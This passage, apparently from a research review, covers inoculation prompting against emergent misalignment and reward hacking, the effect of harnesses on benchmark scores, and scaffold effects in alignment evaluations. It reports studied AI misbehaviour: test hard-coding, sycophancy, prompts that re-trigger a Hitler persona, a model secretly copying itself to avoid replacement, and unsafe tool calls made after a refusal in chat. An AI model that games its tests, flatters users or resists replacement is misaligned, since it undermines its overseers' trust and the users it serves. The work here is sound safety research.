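The more important test was emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow fault causes broad misbehaviour. Models fine-tuned on code with undisclosed security holes may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that after such training, GPT-4o gives misaligned answers to about 20% of a standard set of questions. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to every insecure-code example. When they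 tested it without that line, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. It still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not the coding fault.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts.

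In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before, even though every training example cheated. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

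Inoculation can keep a model from learning a bad behaviour, but it doesn't teach the model a good one that is missing from the data. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most training prompts stating that the user was right made the model less likely to agree with wrong users later. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this test to rule out shortcuts and found that the model rarely went on to correct the user's mistake.

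### Why asking for a trait might suppress it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's default behaviour. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this, because each update pushes up the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 1% after a neutral prompt and 95% after "You always speak in Spanish", the second prompt reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals stays strong because the prompt doesn't mention them.

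To test the idea, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When those examples included "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they included a neutral prompt instead, German spread to Bob's answers. German also spread when the researchers used the Alice prompt but skipped the first stage. The prompt evidently worked because the model already associated Alice with German.

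Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted trait before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But in the hard-coding experiment with Qwen-2-7B, the prompts worked even though none of them drew out any cheating beforehand. A result from Tan and colleagues also fits the pattern poorly. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding "You hate owls" to the training examples prevented this increase, while a prompt about loving birds did not.

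In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers team offered another explanation: the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad persona. The correlations fit both explanations. A third possibility is that the model learns early in training to connect the prompt with the trait, and the prompt then accounts for the trait in later examples. That could explain why prompts that have no effect before training can still inoculate.

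### How the trait comes back

If training ties a trait to a prompt, the trait should return when the prompt is used again. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought misalignment back in the models trained on insecure code. More surprisingly, "You write secure code" did too.

Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could trigger the unwanted trait, though not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler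 in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these figures don't show what usually happens.

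*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in inoculation prompts during a training stage before the final fine-tuning. Related English words still triggered misalignment. For example, "quarantine" raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal activity to find out which prompts bring the trait back after training. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For many other prompts, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer and measured how similar it was to the average state during training with the inoculation prompt.

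This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt brought misalignment back, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Text similarity between the prompts gave correlations of only 0.67 and 0.51. For a model inoculated against capitals, internal similarity gave at least 0.90, while text similarity was useless. The method could help a developer screen prompts, but somebody still has to think of them. The results are correlational, so they don't show that the similar internal state causes the trait to return.

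The trait doesn't always return in full when the inoculation prompt is present at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, some protection remained, so the training had both weakened the trait and tied it to the prompt.

Training a model on its own answers can also help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they used the exact prompt again with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. But training on its own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

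These differences may help explain why results are better in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own reasoning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) by 75–90%, and has begun using it to train Claude. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. However, testing without the training prompt can't show whether other prompts would bring the unwanted behavior back.

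### When the good trait depends on the prompt too

A fixed prompt can also suppress traits the developer wants to keep. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained a model on answers that were both French and playful, with a prompt asking for playfulness. When tested without the prompt, the model showed less of both traits. Some irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed traits. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing with a different prompt from the one used in training. But irrelevant prompts didn't always suppress traits, and in the experiment with capitalised Spanish they made the traits spread more.

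Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings. In the French experiment, this restored most of the good trait and only slightly increased the bad one. In most of their other experiments, the bad trait came back as well, and with insecure code the benefit of inoculation disappeared. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that a trait depends more on a prompt when the wording never changes.

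In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose a more selective remedy. They use varied ordinary prompts for a small set of clean examples, which show only the good trait, and keep the inoculation prompt on all the others. The clean examples are 5% of the data, but they repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training.

Across six pairs of traits, this method kept more of the good trait on average than standard inoculation, and the bad trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts. Repeating the clean examples but keeping the inoculation prompt on all of them helped less, so part of the benefit came from the ordinary prompts. The method resembles mixing bare problems with hinted ones, because both have the model practise the wanted behaviour without help. It depends on selecting the clean examples carefully. When examples of the bad trait were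 mixed in with them, that trait appeared much more often.

### Using an adapter instead of a prompt

A prompt works less reliably if it can't draw out the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, instead use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. They first train one adapter on the bad trait alone, then freeze it and train a second on data that shows both the bad trait and a wanted one. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

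They tested three traits that prompts couldn't elicit: hate speech, which the model refused to write; sycophancy in a model that had not learned to follow instructions; and a cipher the model didn't know. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". All the training answers were in French encoded with this cipher. Models trained with a frozen cipher adapter learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although they never saw an unencoded French word in training. Inoculation prompting did not stop models from learning the cipher.

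A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave less, so most of the benefit depends on the adapter carrying the right trait. Riché and colleagues also found no new triggers left by the basic version, using either their own prompts or an automated search. But it kept less of the good trait than inoculation prompting did, and versions that kept more also left more triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the confidence intervals are wide.

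### Honest answers produced under a cheating prompt

Inoculation keeps the prompt in the input at every update. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested removing it. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test each and an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them. The model cheated 28% of the time. They discarded every cheating answer, checked the remaining 146 honest solutions partly by hand, and trained the model on them without the instruction.

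| Training answers | Cheating prompt at the update | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, written under the cheating prompt | Kept | Fell |
| Honest, written under the cheating prompt | Removed | Rose |

The answers were honest, but the reasoning before them still showed the prompt's influence. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. Training on these examples without the prompt taught the model to reason this way by default. Azarbal and colleagues think this is why cheating rose, but they didn't test it by training on the answers without the reasoning. The same data also raised cheating in GPT-4o. It lowered cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, but by less than when the prompt was kept during training.

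This pattern is expected if a prompt's effects stay tied to the prompt when it is kept during training, but become part of the model's default behaviour when it is removed. Filtering the final answers doesn't prevent this, because the prompt also affects how the model reaches them.

### Do hints work the same way?

Hint reliance compares how likely a solution is with and without the hint, and the same measure could identify a good inoculation prompt. Wichers and colleagues recommend the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted trait, while Xia and colleagues give their hint writer a higher reward when solutions depend less on the hint. Both choices make sense if a model learns a behaviour less well when the prompt already accounts for it.

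The cipher experiment is the closest evidence that this can happen with a skill as well as a habit. The adapter supplied the ability to encode, and the model mostly failed to learn it. A hint that supplies the key idea of a solution might likewise leave the model unable to find such ideas itself, as the programming experiments with hints suggested. But an adapter can do the encoding in every example, whereas a hint usually helps with one problem and leaves the rest to the model.

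Hints also change from problem to problem. If varied wording weakens a model's dependence on a prompt, as Riché and Warncke's results suggest, a skill should become less dependent on hints than on a fixed inoculation prompt. That might help explain why models trained with hints usually improve on problems without them. This is a guess, because most of the inoculation experiments used supervised fine-tuning on traits, while the hint experiments used reinforcement learning on problem-solving.

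Liao and colleagues found that removing hints before the update gave worse unaided scores than keeping them. This points against a simple parallel, because if keeping a prompt always tied more of the learning to it, removing the hints should have improved those scores. Perhaps the harm from training on text the model would rarely write by itself outweighed any gain from reducing its dependence on the hints.

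## What does a capability score obtained with a scaffold say about the model?

The researchers in the earlier sections could remove a scaffold or train a second model without it, but someone reading a benchmark table can rarely do either. The table gives one score for a finished model in a particular harness, and people use that score to answer quite different questions.

### Three readings of one score

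A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know what the system can do, meaning the model in a particular harness with a particular budget. The score measures that directly, as long as the company will use the same harness on similar work.

A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has to consider better harnesses than the one used in the test. If a model breaks into a practice network in 40% of attempts with a simple harness, users may well raise that figure after a few months of improving the harness. The score is then a lower bound on what the model could do with a better one. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that the independent evaluator METR treats its own published figures as lower bounds.

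A researcher comparing two training methods and a company planning to build its own harness around the model both want to know what the model itself has learned and will carry over to a new setting. Of the ways to read a single score, this is the hardest to support.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the whole agent, when only the last reading is well defined. In an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness that scores 100% on 25 public puzzle games by replaying human moves. That score correctly describes the system, but no model contributed to it.

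### Two scores for the same model

The full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 135 such games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The benchmark scores each level by dividing a human baseline's number of actions by the player's and squaring the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

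When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored at most 0.5%. The Foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried those harnesses on the whole public set. With one of them, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, up from 0% without a harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

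The harness apparently helped with one unfamiliar game, TR87, and not with another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls TR87 a known environment, but it was not one of the three games the researchers had targeted. The Foundation presents these results as evidence that harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones, but they are better evidence that a model scoring 0% can still have a good deal of ability.

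ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness sends back past moves and the model's visible replies, in which it can leave itself notes. It leaves out the model's private reasoning, and it drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises old turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

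| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Adapter also cost less at every effort level. The gap persisted in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

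Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score without naming the harness in that sentence. Many outlets then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92.

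### ARC Prize's policy and the objections to it

At first, the official leaderboard accepted only models accessed through a general-purpose interface, all with the same short system prompt. The Foundation wanted to exclude systems overfitted to particular public games or to ARC-AGI-3 games in general, because their scores would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argues that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so a general intelligence should too.

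In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions that no user of ChatGPT or Codex would meet. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old turns. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both settings on.

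ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now allows the organisation to report results from both harnesses, separately and with labels. By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, and it publishes its code and replays of the games. Systems with custom harnesses can go on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize mostly doesn't verify. The policy limits each run to $10,000, though the published GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. It uses the result of a single run instead of an average.

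Reporting both scores makes sense because the Adapter score is closer to what OpenAI's customers get and the Standard score gives a common basis for comparing companies. But the Standard harness doesn't isolate the model's own ability. Human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, while the model had to reconstruct its thinking from its notes, so the test partly measures how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize also can't be sure that a commercial model is working alone, because the provider may run its own tools behind the interface. The Foundation even expects providers to end up building the best harness ideas into what runs behind the interface, much as step-by-step prompting became part of OpenAI's o1.

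### Large gaps on other benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group, reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It found no other part of the benchmark setup that mattered as much.

Zhang and colleagues collect examples of larger differences between harnesses. On a small version of the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness and 34% in a generalist one. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness.

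Zhang and colleagues conclude that harnesses often matter at least as much as models on long tasks. That depends on which models and harnesses are compared. Six models from the top of a leaderboard will have similar scores almost by definition, and including one bad harness is enough to make harnesses look important.

Starace ran a more controlled test of five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points (14 if attempts that hit a software fault count as failures), but GPT-5.5's by only four to six. Opus also gained more from the structured scaffolds on these questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold had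 a different set of web tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

### Small gaps between good harnesses

In February 2026, METR checked whether its scaffolds were lowering models' scores. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. One of its scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

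METR compared the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

The products may have been at a disadvantage. Their makers designed them for work with a person watching, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user. METR had also paired each model with whichever METR scaffold seemed to suit it better in preliminary tests.

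In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Each model's success rate differed by zero to eight points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### Why the findings differ

The most informative explanation is that a harness matters when it drops information the agent can't recover. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks in which the agent sees a fact early and needs it later. A small OpenAI model succeeded every time when it had the full history, and also when the harness dropped old turns but the model could look the fact up again. When the harness dropped old turns and the model couldn't look the fact up, success fell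 to 7.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A small Claude model showed the same contrast.

In a coding task, most of what the agent needs stays in files it can reopen, so a plain loop may lose little. But in an ARC-AGI-3 game, a rule the model has worked out may exist only in its reasoning. Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games to try to find out which part of the Standard harness hurt performance.

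| Harness | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites the model to keep notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises old turns, keeps private reasoning, no invitation | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together recovered most of the gap without any private reasoning. These figures are rough, because Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already large and counted one run per cell. Two runs of the Standard harness on one game scored 58 and 18.

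The token budget can also affect the score. Suppose a task takes 200,000 tokens in one harness and 8 million in another. Both succeed if there is no limit, but the second fails if the limit is a million tokens. The 40-fold difference in token use that Vats and Golev found could therefore have become a large gap in success rates under a tighter budget.

The two sets of studies also compared different kinds of harness. METR compared four well-made, general-purpose loops. According to an analysis of the same leaderboard by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, the generalist harness in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so badly makes the model write Python for every action. And "up to" figures give only the largest of many gaps.

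Results still differ on how much a scaffold adds. Claude Code added 9.5 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, but METR detected no gain from it when testing the same model. The two tests used different tasks and baseline harnesses, and METR's may have been too imprecise to detect a moderate gain. The ICML study may also be imprecise, since eight points there is only four tasks.

### A gap between harnesses is not a training effect

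All these comparisons test one trained model in several harnesses. A lower score in one harness may mean it lacks something any model would need. The rich ALFWorld harness greatly helped even the untrained model, so a large gap between harnesses can exist before training begins.

The model may also have overfitted to the harness it trained in. OpenAI's account of its training makes this plausible for its models, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that training Claude inside Claude Code gives Anthropic an advantage that may not carry over to other harnesses. But GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 100% and 70.3% fit either explanation. To attribute the gap to training, we would need to know how the model would have done in the Standard harness if OpenAI had trained it differently. The experiments with hints allowed this kind of comparison because they included a copy of the same model trained without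 hints.

Equal scores also don't rule out that the training weakened what the model learned. A model that does equally well in Claude Code and ReAct might have done better in both after different training.

### An invented example

Suppose two developers each train a model in their own harness. An evaluator then tests both models in both harnesses and in a minimal harness that neither developer used. These numbers are made up.

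| Model | A's harness | B's harness | Minimal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 52% | 45% |
| Model B | 66% | 72% | 58% |

A customer who will use each product as sold should prefer A, which scores 80% against B's 72%. A company with its own harness should probably prefer B, which holds up better outside the harness it is sold with. Someone assessing danger learns that A can reach at least 80% and B at least 72%, but not which would score higher if both had the best possible harness.

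We can't tell from these four scores how much each model gains from working in its own harness. A loses 28 points in the other developer's harness and B loses only six, but A's harness might be better for any model. If it were 11 points better, and each model gained 17 points from using its own harness, A would still lose 28 points (17 + 11) and B would still lose six (17 − 11).

The minimal harness helps to estimate how much each model's own harness favours it. B leads by 13 points in the minimal harness, trails by 14 in A's and leads by 20 in its own. If the minimal harness handicaps both models equally, A's harness favours A by 27 points and B's favours B by seven. The calculation is invalid if the handicap is unequal, for example because the minimal harness depends on keeping notes and A is worse at that.

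Even a home advantage of 27 points doesn't show that training weakened what A learned. Suppose A's score in the minimal harness rose from 40% before agent training to 45% after it. Training didn't make A worse there, but A may still have learned less than it could have. To check, the developer could train a copy of the original model for just as long in a mixture of harnesses. If the copy scores 60% in the minimal harness, training in a single harness left A 15 points lower than it could have been. If the copy also scores 45%, training in a single harness didn't reduce A's score there.

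### What developers should report

The evidence needed depends on the claim that a developer wants the score to support.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| What this system can do | The harness and its version, tools, what it keeps of the history and reasoning, the budget, the number of runs |
| What the model could do with better help | The best of several harnesses, including the developer's own, and how much effort went into improving them |
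| What the model has learned | Scores in a shared minimal harness and in an unfamiliar full one, and which harnesses the model trained in |
| Whether a training scaffold weakened learning | The same scores before training, and for a copy trained without the scaffold |

For the lower bound, developers should choose the best harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another. If three harnesses each have a true success rate of 50%, and their results on 50 tasks are independent, the highest score will average about 56% by luck alone. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote and revised their own ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, and results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect, so testing only a few attempts could easily underestimate what a model can do.

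Published proposals cover the first two claims fairly well. Zhang and colleagues ask everyone to disclose the harness, and to compare models either in one fixed harness or by testing every model in every harness. The second method also shows how often rankings reverse between harnesses. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues would test a model in the harness people will use, or take its best score across several harnesses if the question is about maximum ability.

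These designs can separate a model from its harness, but not from its training history. A fixed harness favours any model that trained in a similar one, and readers can't correct for that without knowing which harnesses each model trained in. Outside evaluators can run the minimal and unfamiliar harnesses themselves, but only the developer can supply the earlier checkpoint or the control copy. Full grids would be expensive at ARC Prize's prices, but a developer could reduce the cost by running the extra harnesses on a random sample of tasks and reporting the margin of error.

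## What does an alignment result obtained with a scaffold say about the model?

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so even one success is strong evidence of ability. One good result on an alignment test is much weaker evidence of what the model will do in other settings. For example, a model may refuse to attack a computer network when asked in a chat window, but attack it when given a terminal and told to finish the job.

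*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the harness and C is the context, such as who uses and supervises the system. Its example is two imagined medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone can't reveal that the two systems behave differently.

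A tester can't apply a standard correction for a scaffold, because its effect can differ between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models, some with a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. The prompt raised one model to the top score for such help and left another's score unchanged.

A model may look safe in one harness and unsafe in another for three possible reasons. The measurement may have changed while the behaviour stayed the same, the model may behave differently in different settings, or training may have improved its behaviour only in settings like those used in training.

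### When the measurement changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four benchmarks. BBQ covers social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The third tests for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with opinions the user has stated. The fourth tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers those that only sound dangerous.

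The models answered directly and in three simple harnesses, which Gringras calls scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The first harness was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the draft answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

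The average share of safe answers was 75.9% with no harness, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two points as negligible, and the effects of ReAct and the critic were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The critic had a small effect on average but large effects in both directions on individual benchmarks. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions where the passage states the answer, it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic was instructed to look for bias, which may have pushed models to say that the passage doesn't answer the question even when it does. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias raised the share of such answers from 9.4% to 31.6%.

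Map-reduce caused a different problem by losing the answer options. Suppose a passage mentions a nurse and an engineer without saying who was late, and the options are the nurse, the engineer and "can't be determined". One of the separate calls might receive only the sub-question "Who was more likely to be late?" In the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras traced, the options appeared in half of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered sub-questions. The final call, which chose the answer, received the options again.

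Gringras then restored the options in every call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

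Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4. So for Opus, most of the apparent loss of safety came from the missing options. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

Question format matters even without a harness. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. It also changed which model resisted sycophancy best, from GPT-5.2 with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus) to Opus without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the increases of 5 to 20 points combine the effects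 of format and scoring.

Open-ended questions produced higher safety scores, so map-reduce can't have lowered scores just by making the questions open-ended. A more likely cause is that the final call had to choose among options the earlier calls had never considered.

The choice of grader can also create or reverse a result. In one of Gringras's analyses of DeepSeek, the score fell 14.2 points with a keyword-based scorer but rose 3.6 with a language-model judge. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 grader that reported about twice as many murders as it should have in simulated scenarios, and the error varied between the models being compared. In another case, a gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when the researchers tested both in the same session.

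A tester can check for measurement problems by having another grader score the same outputs, reading a sample of them, restoring anything the harness dropped, and running both conditions together. If the gap disappears under these checks, it is not evidence that behaviour changed.

### When the same model behaves differently

Gringras's sycophancy results are harder to attribute to a general scoring error, because two models' scores moved in opposite directions on the same questions. With map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average across five models rose by only 0.4 points.

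About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time with such a mention and 46.0% without one. The two groups contain different questions, so the mentions may not have caused the difference. Under map-reduce, four of the five models ended up between 29.8% and 33.4%, after starting anywhere from 11% to 49%. The harness removed most of the differences between them, so a sycophancy score measured this way is little help in judging which of these models flatters users most.

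Across the whole study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of harness explained only 0.5%. The harness could still have large effects on particular models, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

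The study has important limits. Its harnesses had no web search or other external tools, and its benchmarks don't cover sabotage or deception. Opus 4.6 also did much of the work on the software that tested it, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out. The biggest limit is that most scores come from quiz answers, while the main worry about agents is their actions.

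Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to inferring how an agent will behave from a model's questionnaire answers. A typical questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent might learn of its replacement from a cheerful email about an upgrade, between a chat about lunch and a fire-safety policy, with nobody suggesting that it copy itself.

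An agent in a real case receives far more information than a model answering a questionnaire, and most of that information is irrelevant. The agent puts together its own actions instead of picking one from a list. It acts over many steps and adapts to what happens. Its harness may also add memory and planning, which change how it reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that anyone who treats questionnaire answers as evidence about agents needs to show that the answers predict what agents do.

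That demand for evidence seems right, but the differences alone don't prove that the answers fail to predict behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and some of it concerns ability rather than alignment. For example, they cite a harness that raised success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but getting better at arithmetic doesn't necessarily make a model less honest.

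Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Behavior Beyond Text*, which compares models' refusals in chat with their actions. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, such as making a trade without approval, and gave five open models each request in two versions, one in chat and one with tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those with an empty approval field.

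| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

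The prompts with tools also named specific tools to use, so the two versions differ in wording as well as in what the model could do. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at text and actions from the same run. Each of the six models tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained.

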